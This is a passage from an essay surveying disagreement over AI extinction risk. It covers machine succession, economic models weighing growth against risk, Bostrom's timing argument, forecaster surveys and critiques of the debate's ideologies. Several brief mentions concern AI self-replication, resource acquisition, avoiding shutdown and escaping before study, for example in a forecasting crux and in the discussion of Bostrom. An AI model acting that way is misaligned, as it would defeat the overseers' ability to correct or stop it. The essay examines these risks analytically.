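Robin Hanson's position is more qualified, since he doesn't ask people to step aside. He points out that our biological descendants would also hold values we would find strange or repellent, just as many of our values would have appalled a medieval peasant. If we accept such change in them, he argues, we need a better reason to reject it in machines than what they are made of. He would rather protect people through laws that humans and machines share than by trying to set the machines' values permanently.

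Hanson is right that nobody can freeze values, but the way they change also matters. Children grow up alongside older generations who argue with them, so the old have some influence over what the young become. An AI that took over in a year would allow no such influence. Our great-great-grandchildren will also almost certainly be able to feel pleasure and pain, whatever they believe.

Nobody knows whether machines could have feelings. In the 2023 dialogue, Deutsch argued that the brain does nothing but compute, so a machine running the right program would have feelings too. He imagined replacing a brain's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, and said the person wouldn't notice. Pinker was less sure. He said observers wouldn't notice, but for the person it might be like falling asleep, until a body that still talked and worked had "no one home". He thought no experiment could settle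 which view was right. If he is right about that, people could hand the world to machines and never be able to find out whether the machines felt anything. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared a world of advanced technology with no one there to enjoy it to a Disneyland without children. Anyone who plans to survive by moving into a computer faces the same doubt about whether they would still feel anything.

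Even machines with rich inner lives could be bad successors to humanity. They might spend eternity enjoying paper clips, or be cruel to one another. Sutton expects power to go to the most intelligent beings, but those beings would not necessarily be kind.

Succession by machines also raises the problem of consent. Moravec was free to give way to machines himself, but he couldn't agree to it on behalf of eight billion other people. Parents choose to have children and usually decide what to leave them, but most people have never been asked whether they want machines as heirs. A company that built such machines without asking would be giving away what belongs to other people.

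### Torres's charge

In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Émile Torres argues that the best-known opponents of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also want people to disappear. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a halt to building superintelligence. Torres points out that their institute still wants people to build it once they know how to do so safely, and hopes for a posthuman future. The essay distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. In Torres's view, Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction.

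Torres quotes Yudkowsky as telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he isn't worried about a better organism replacing him: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." In another conversation, Yudkowsky said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life, he would ultimately do it. He has also questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children if people could have enhanced ones.

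Yudkowsky can reply that the sacrifice was hypothetical, and Torres reports him insisting that it isn't "the trade-off we are faced with". Killing people is also morally very different from letting them change. In one of the quoted passages, Yudkowsky sees the case for letting a living person choose eternal youth without upgrading their brain. If a species ended because all its members had chosen to become something else, there would be no victims in the way there are in a massacre.

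But this reply answers concerns about people who are already alive better than concerns about the species. If society came to see having an ordinary child as cruel, *Homo sapiens* could die out within a few generations without anyone being killed. Torres is right that this is a real disagreement about what is worth saving, and people who support a halt because they want their species to continue should know that some of their allies don't share that aim.

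The charge doesn't show that the warnings are mistaken. Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone but, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks no one could ever control a superintelligence, and therefore calls for a permanent ban. The charge also doesn't apply to everyone who fears extinction. Bernie Sanders, for example, is not known to want to upload his mind.

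### One future, several verdicts

Suppose that by 2200 no biological humans remain, and their machine successors have spread to other stars, where they make art, do science and are happy. Moravec would consider this a triumph, while Torres would consider it the extinction of our species, however pleasant the successors' lives were. Yudkowsky's view would depend on what had happened to the people. If they had chosen to become those machines, he could welcome it as the transhumanist future he has always hoped for. If the machines had killed them, he would presumably mourn the dead but still think the outcome far better than a galaxy filled with paper clips.

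If Moravec's successors were just as clever and productive but felt nothing, they would still carry on human culture, and their future could look exactly the same from the outside as one with conscious machines. But for anyone who thinks value depends on experience, the universe would contain virtually nothing of value.

These differences affect what people do now, even when they agree on how likely each future is. Someone who expects succession and welcomes it has little reason to give anything up to delay AI, except perhaps to make sure that our AI successors can feel. But people who want the human species to continue would be alarmed by even a perfectly aligned superintelligence if its owners planned to replace humanity with something better.

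Even Bryan Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky depends on this kind of choice. Read literally, its terms count only biological humans as survivors, so Caplan would lose if everyone had happily uploaded their minds to computers.

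## How much risk of extinction faster growth is worth

Two optimists might agree that advanced AI would make people much richer and healthier, and agree on the chance that it would kill everyone. They could still disagree about whether to build it, because one might accept a larger risk for the same reward. Economists can make such choices explicit by using the price of a small reduction in the risk of death, which is implied by how much governments decide to pay for safer roads and cleaner air.

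### When to stop using a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones applied this method to extinction. In his first model, each year that people use an advanced AI, consumption grows at a rate g and the AI kills everyone with probability d. People choose how many years to use it, and if they survive, they keep the standard of living they have reached.

Using AI for one more year makes people richer by g in every later year, but has a probability d of losing all those years. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should continue while d × v is less than g, so they should stop when v reaches g/d.

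In the United States, v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, is about 6. Officials value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

Jones supposes that g is 10% and d is 1%, and admits that he made up the risk figure. People should then stop when v has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and v rises by g each year. The stopping time T is therefore the solution to v + gT = g/d, where v is today's value:

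T = 1/d − v/g

With Jones's numbers, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. The chance of surviving all 40 years would be about 67%, so people with these preferences should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold increase in consumption.

Economists often assume that extra consumption loses value faster than it does under logarithmic utility. They measure how fast by risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a risk aversion of 2, doubling today's consumption adds as much to well-being as increasing it from the doubled level to infinity. The value of a year of life then reaches 10 times annual consumption when consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes about 4.5 years. The chance of surviving those years is 96%.

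So two people who agree about AI can differ by 35 years on when to stop, just because one cares more about being very rich. But if both think d is 2%, g/d is only 5, which is already below 6, so Americans with either set of preferences should stop at once.

Poorer people might accept more risk. Under logarithmic utility, v is about 3 for someone who consumes a twentieth as much as the average American, and the formula implies that continuing for 20 years is worth the risk to that person even when d is 2%. Jones points out that people with little to live on have more to gain from such a gamble. But extinction would also kill those who rejected the gamble, so any decision would force some people to take more risk than they wanted or give up growth they badly needed.

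The 40-year answer is the least convincing part of the model. Under logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, an implication Jones himself finds unappealing. In the model, growth also stops once people stop using the AI. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) adds growth from other sources, which weakens the case for a large gamble because people can get richer without it.

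### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He calculates the largest risk of extinction worth taking for each of three rewards.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
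|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds that, at a risk aversion of 2, people would accept hardly more risk of extinction for infinite wealth than for 10% growth, but halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from about 5% to 29%. A rich person gains little from another car but can gain a great deal from another decade of life. Extra years are also directly comparable with the years lost to extinction. If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and people valued every year equally, they would break even at a 50% chance of extinction. Jones's figures are lower mainly because he gives less weight to distant years.

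This supports Max More's emphasis on ageing. An optimist who expects AI to bring only cheaper goods should be cautious, while one who expects it to defeat ageing has reason to accept a far larger risk. But the second optimist must also think that defeating ageing requires the dangerous AI. If safer and more specialised systems could produce the same cures, longer lives would not be a reason to take the risk.

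Jones gets a stranger result when he gives more weight to the far future. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because so much is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because the population in that version of the model grows faster for ever, which makes the future more than ten times as valuable. That conclusion assumes the only choice is between AI now and no AI ever. People who cared about the far future could instead wait for a safer AI and still have nearly all of that future left. Jones agrees that delay may be best while people can still reduce the risk.

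### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. It begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

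How much to spend on reducing the risk depends on what the money can achieve. In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Unlimited spending would eliminate half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. On these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Nobody knows the true numbers, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. Toby Ord suggested 0.1% for all existential risks together, a tenth of that 1%. Jones gives no weight to future generations in these calculations. When Jones counts one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending in the main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

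In a third of Jones's simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing on reducing the risk, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. A sceptical optimist who puts the danger at 0.1% and a pessimist who thinks alignment research is hopeless can therefore both accept his method and still oppose spending. The weakest part of the calculation is the effectiveness of spending, which Jones assumed because there is no record from which to measure it. His work gives strong reason to find out what safety research can achieve, but weaker support for any particular budget.

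Thornley and the philosopher Carl Shulman also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think safety advocates should rely on this analysis in politics rather than on arguments about the far future. If all possible future people count, they argue, governments should reduce the risk of extinction even at extreme cost to the people who elected them, and no democratic government could adopt such a policy.

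### Whether faster growth could make people safer

All these calculations assume that people must trade growth against safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, questioned this in the original 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. The paper described a "time of perils" in which people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. Tyler Cowen recommended the argument in *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) on Marginal Revolution.

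The later version, which Aschenbrenner wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, separates two kinds of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) call the first "state risk" in *Existential Risk and Growth*, their slides for a January 2025 conference. It is the risk of living with a dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, so the total danger depends on how long people remain at each level of technology. If a dangerous stage carries a 0.5% risk each year, people have a 61% chance of surviving it if it lasts a century and a 78% chance if they pass through it in 50 years. If growth stops during that stage, they face the same risk every year until it eventually kills them.

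As people get richer, they value their lives more and each dollar matters less to them, so they spend more on safety. The annual risk of extinction may therefore rise at first and then fall, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the data seem to fit the idea that societies give safety more priority over growth as they get richer.

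The second kind is transition risk, which comes from developing something new. If people must run 100 experiments and each has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, they have about a 90% chance of survival whether they finish in ten years or a hundred. But speed lowers that chance if hurried experiments are more dangerous than the same experiments done one at a time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster AI development would lower the total risk, or at least not raise it, under three assumptions:

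- AI speeds up technology in general.
- The danger comes from the level of technology, or rises not much more than in proportion to the speed of development.
- Policymakers make the best trade-off between consumption and safety.

The AI-risk argument is mostly about transition risk, since the decisive danger comes with building the first system that people can't control. The second assumption is doubtful for this kind of risk because alignment researchers need time to study each model. Dario Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, building the same series of models over two years would be more dangerous than building it over four.

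The third assumption, that policy is near the best available, is even harder to believe. One reason is that Jones thinks people are very likely spending too little on AI safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that if safety measures follow a fixed timetable, faster technological progress can outpace them. In one of their examples, this reduces the chance of surviving forever from positive to zero.

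Greater wealth may not make countries or companies more cautious when they fear each other. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the first version of Aschenbrenner's paper, objected that fear of conquest can lead a country to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich it is. Fear of losing the AI race could drive companies in the same way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models such a race. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but it can either raise or lower the chance of disaster.

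Another critic, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, imagines a society that faces little danger today but would have to pass through a very dangerous period to become safe. It might do better to stay where it is, since at a risk of 0.01% a year it could expect to last 10,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the near future can justify slowing down. So in their model, people who care about the long run have more reason to hurry than people who care only about the next century, which is the opposite of how the debate usually goes.

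The argument refutes the idea that stagnation is perfectly safe, but it doesn't justify accelerating everything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that it has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI, or on whether they should slow particular kinds of AI development. In a December 2025 version, they conclude more cautiously that the growth rate that minimises the risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Someone who wants a faster cure for cancer and a slower path to superintelligence can agree with this conclusion.

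### Six centuries or millions of years

Cowen also has an argument for faster growth that holds even if growth doesn't make people safer. It rests on a guess he made in a talk at Stanford, that advanced civilisation has perhaps 600 or 700 years left. After 600 years, growth of 3% a year would leave people about 350 times richer than growth of 2%. Cowen thought there wasn't enough value after those centuries to justify playing it safe everywhere.

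Longtermists, who give great weight to people who might live in the distant future, think civilisation could last for millions of years or more. Over that time, the growth rate hardly matters, because growth has to end. One of Jason Crawford's critics pointed out that an economy that kept growing at today's rate for 10,000 years would end up 10^200 times larger, while the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Faster growth would therefore bring people to the limit only a few centuries or millennia sooner.

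Crawford doesn't share Cowen's short horizon, and told the critic that he very much wants civilisation to last for millions or billions of years. But he didn't trust anyone to extrapolate that far. People might find ways to create value by rearranging matter, without using more of it. He asked whether anyone was sure enough that growth would be brief to postpone it for as long as civilisation has existed. His doubt about extrapolating is reasonable, but it applies to the benefits of growth in the far future as much as to its limits.

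Cowen's guess also raises a difficulty for longtermists, because a high risk of collapse makes safety seem urgent but also shortens the future that safety would protect. If civilisation lasts 650 years on average because of a constant risk of collapse, that risk is about 0.15% a year. If people removed all danger for the next century and the old risk then returned, they would gain only one extra century on average. This is the main idea behind the philosopher David Thorstad's paper "High risk, low reward", which Harris (2023) outlines in *Summary*.

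Longtermists see enormous value in preventing extinction, but that value depends on the danger being temporary or on people being able to lower it permanently. Halving the yearly risk permanently would double civilisation's expected life. People therefore needn't treat Cowen's 600 or 700 years as fixed, because what they do about the risk could make the period much longer or shorter.

### Very small chances of a very large future

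Crawford hopes for a long future, but he still distrusts the arithmetic behind Pascal's mugging, which values a one-in-a-million chance of helping a thousand trillion future people as much as the certainty of helping a billion. One critic replied that the danger isn't tiny, since Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. Crawford answered that his one-in-a-million figure referred to how much a choice could change the odds, and that every available path carries some risk.

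The argument should be about how much easier it is to speed up growth than to reduce the risk from AI. Crawford thought it much more obvious that people could raise GDP growth by a percentage point or two than that they could prevent an AI catastrophe, because economists have history and data to work from and can learn from failed policies. He also thought safety researchers were much more likely to discover too late that they had focused on the wrong things. A critic found a tenfold difference plausible, though higher than the critic's own guess, and a thousandfold difference indefensible. Researchers can test a safety method on today's AI systems within hours or weeks, while nobody can run an experiment on the whole world's economy. This advantage may shrink if lessons from current systems don't carry over to superintelligence.

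Not all longtermists accept everything the arithmetic implies, either. One respondent to Crawford said he wouldn't accept a delay of 10 million years, and the deaths of everyone now alive, to cut the risk by 0.001%. He added that Nick Bostrom also rejects such extreme trades. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom declines to sacrifice the interests of existing people even if machines could get more well-being from the same resources. Another critic suggested treating conflicting moral views as parties that must negotiate, so that the view with the largest numbers doesn't always win. Both ideas leave room for Crawford's concern for the living without specifying how much weight it should have.

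### Bostrom on timing for people now alive

Bostrom's earlier calculation for utilitarians favoured delays of millions of years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now and gets a very different answer. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, where patients who never have the operation will still die.

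In his simplest calculation, the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years on average. Building it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

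People can also delay superintelligence until the risk falls, although some of them will die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, the average person is best off waiting about nine years, until the risk is about 19%. Someone with ten years left to live should wait only four months, and someone with 75 years left should wait nearly 15 years. Bostrom also expects poor and unhappy people to want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose.

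The same method works for a person who cares only about humanity's survival. The calculation then replaces the risk of individual death with the yearly risk of extinction from other dangers. If that risk is 0.1% and a successful superintelligence would remove it, the best wait is about 38 years, until the danger from AI is below 1%. This is 29 years longer than the best wait when only the survival of people now alive counts, under the same assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research advances.

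Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When Bostrom also assumes this aversion to risk, the best delays grow longer. Giving less weight to distant years usually has the same effect, but it becomes a reason to hurry if life after superintelligence would be much better than life today.

The comparison with surgery leaves out two important differences. A patient chooses the operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would choose it for everyone. A patient who dies also leaves other people behind, while extinction would leave no one. Jones notes that in his own model a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people feel that extinction is worse. Someone who wants their children, their language or their life's work to outlast them has a reason to be more careful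 than Bostrom's averages suggest, even if they don't care about people millions of years from now.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that only living people matter, but thought this could be one part of a more complicated view. A critic in the same discussion worried that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general case for speed. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as a defence of accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

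Bostrom's practical advice is less reckless than that charge implies. He recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly, then pausing before using the system fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the real system, so a pause of months or a few years at that point could achieve more than a longer one earlier. But a badly managed pause could drive the work underground or into military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

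Bostrom's advice works only if researchers can study a finished superintelligence before it escapes and the leading company can wait without being overtaken. The break-ins of 2026 make the first condition less certain. He thinks the least harmful way to pause is for the leader to give up part of its lead, but he says any such lead is only a few months. In several of his scenarios the best pause is longer than that, so the leader's rivals would have to stop as well.

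## Beliefs, friendships, politics and money as explanations of the split

Optimists defend their views on AI with premises about recovery, substitution, adaptation and the value of growth, but people don't always hold a view for the reasons they give. *Why They Disagree* sorts what "doomers" and "boomers" say on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. This is a good way to find where two arguments diverge, but it doesn't show whether the speakers reached their conclusions through those premises or found the premises afterwards. A more direct test is to bring opponents together, make sure they understand each other, and see whether anyone changes their estimate of the risk.

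### Eight weeks of argument between opponents

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran such a test in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024 by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of these sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

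Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They were forecasting extinction or a million-year collapse, in which either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe because it excludes a future in which billions of people live permanently under machine control.

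Hardly anyone changed their mind. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of the political and public response to AI that spring rather than their opponents' arguments.

Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Holding on to their views doesn't prove they were stubborn, since an argument people already know gives them little reason to change their minds. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the result may not apply to people with milder views.

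Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. The one that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

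For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would by 2030 halve their estimates of the risk. If so, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. For sceptics, it was whether the typical superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

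Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than to follow it out of tribal loyalty. Learning this way is reasonable, but it makes people's conclusions depend on whom they trust.

Other answers suggest that the stated premises do matter. The median estimate among concerned participants would fall from 25% to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle. Sceptics' estimates again wouldn't change, because they never depended on solving alignment. Many sceptics doubted that AI would develop dangerous goals by default, or thought that killing everyone would be very hard. Still, people are poor judges of what would change their minds. Most concerned participants said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some then lowered them because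 politicians had begun to pay attention.

The two groups agreed more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances (40% and 30%) that within a thousand years AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as halving the population or making most people miserable. But they differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

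Sceptics and concerned participants disagreed more fundamentally about which claim needs extraordinary evidence. Sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and distrusted long chains of theory. Concerned participants thought it extraordinary that people would survive alongside something smarter, and gave such theory more weight. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the participants' conclusions might have caused this difference. Anyone who predicts a break with all precedent has to rely on theory, because precedent can't support the prediction. If so, a person's preference for theory or precedent may be partly a justification they found after reaching their conclusion.

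### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly polls a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026, the experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. Most people in both groups were also optimistic about AI. About 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

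A few weeks later the panel's median expert estimated a 5% chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the chance at 2% if AI advances slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it advances rapidly. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that rapid progress would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before the deaths reached a tenth of humanity, so resilience, at least, seems to be a real source of disagreement.

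Past accuracy might help to decide between the camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions from the institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on four tests of AI ability, while experts had given 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, likewise found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

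Superforecasters' record is a good reason to distrust their predictions of when AI will advance, but the institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on all the tournament's settled questions and their views about existential risk.

The institute has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models. In September the median forecast from four leading models was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than twice the experts' figure. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's test in July, but a good record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence that a model can forecast the next 74 years. The models also learned from what people on both sides have written, so they aren't neutral.

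### Forums, mentors and politics

Many concerned optimists learned about the danger from the same small group of people. Alexander points to a 62-page debate about strategy from October 2013 whose participants included Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI's entire safety team. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 experiment, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. Before the experiment, sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, and has since joined Anthropic himself.

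In such a community, an idea that outsiders find bizarre can come to seem obvious. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Peter McCluskey, who took part in the 2022 tournament. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI was mostly hype. He was therefore unprepared to explain why he thought people were underestimating AI. But the tournament's results suggest that they were, so people in a sheltered community can still be well informed.

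Shared forums do more to explain why people take superintelligence seriously than to explain which side they choose. Max More and Yudkowsky were both active on the Extropian mailing list, and Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky for years, including when they wrote for the same blog.

Distrust of regulation is another possible cause. People may find a danger harder to believe in if the remedy is a policy they hate. In a 2014 study of attitudes to climate change, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found that Republicans were more sceptical of warming after reading about a solution based on government regulation than after reading about a free-market one. Marc Andreessen might be an example, since he opposes strict rules and dismisses the danger from AI.

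But several people don't fit this pattern. Yudkowsky began as a libertarian who planned to evade AI regulation, and he now wants a treaty that countries would enforce by bombing data centres. Steven Pinker finds most extinction scenarios preposterous, yet he wants governments to regulate AI. Politics seems to explain some people's views of the danger, but it better predicts which remedies they favour.

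Politics may have more influence on people who are only now forming an opinion. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, President Donald Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX" (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). The White House also reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, wants to ban AI far more capable than people. A voter who has never read Nick Bostrom can now adopt a politician's opinion about extinction, which hardly anyone could have done in the 1990s.

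### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the two sides in the quarrel over AI risk share an underlying ideology. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of a Singularity), cosmism (the hope that intelligence will spread through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements are driving the race to build artificial general intelligence.

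Gebru and Torres argue that people who want such AI quickly and people who fear it both speed up the race to build it. Both groups say it will decide humanity's future, which, on this argument, makes it seem worth enormous investment and draws attention away from the harm AI companies already do. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes, which are easier to test.

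The history partly supports the thesis. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. The movements have also shared members, forums and a hope of surpassing human limits. The thesis helps to explain why people afraid of superintelligence founded companies to build it.

Critics such as Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, reply that the label lumps together people who oppose one another. Guillaume Verdon's accelerationism began as a reaction against effective altruism, and Yudkowsky would consider bombing the kind of data centre that Verdon wants built. The technoprogressive sociologist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh object that the thesis neglects transhumanism's left wing. It also barely covers Julian Simon, Pinker or Matt Ridley, whose optimism came from economics and long-run data.

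Shared intellectual origins can't by themselves explain why the two sides disagree. Gebru and Torres could answer that they set out to explain the race to build AI, not the split, and that both sides still want a posthuman future. Yudkowsky and Verdon do both want one. But they disagree about whether to stop building superintelligence or build it faster, which is a very large disagreement, particularly for people who don't want a posthuman future.

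The link with eugenics is a good reason to ask which lives these movements would consider better and who would decide, but it has little bearing on whether an AI system would resist being shut down. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which researchers who reject eugenics still use.

### Who gains from the warnings, and from the backlash

Alexander lists the main theories cynics have about why AI companies warn of extinction. The warnings might be advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. They might distract people from present harms. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* make a related complaint, that speculation about the future crowds out work on discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Or companies might want rules that only large, well-connected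 firms could satisfy, as Andreessen argued in 2023.

Alexander's first answer is that people without a stake in the companies are worried too. He cites the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of whom had no company ties. Over half of those surveyed gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

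These figures are hard to reconcile with a corporate plot, although worried researchers may have been more willing to fill in the survey. Grace, who has led the series since 2016, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings. Question wording also matters. The institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at only 5%, but their question was about mass deaths, while the researchers' question also covered a future in which people survive but permanently lose power.

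Alexander's second answer is that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology, so an interest he acquired later can't have caused the belief. In 2017 Amodei spoke publicly of his fear that competing developers would neglect safety. People have also risked money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Taking such a risk is strong evidence that someone is sincere, but they can still be wrong about the danger from AI.

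A company can also profit from a fear that its founders sincerely hold. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf told a reporter that the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thinks Anthropic has always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about ordinary errors. The Center for AI Safety, which worries a great deal about catastrophes, also drew attention to the change in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, describing it as the removal of a core safety commitment.

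Competition could explain the change even if the company was sincere, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. But if competition can make a sincere company abandon a promise, outsiders have good reason to want promises that a law or an independent evaluator can enforce.

Tyler Johnston makes the reverse accusation, that people with ties to the AI industry are promoting the backlash against safety. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts attacking safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the accounts had links to Andreessen's firm, the political committee Leading the Future or the White House.

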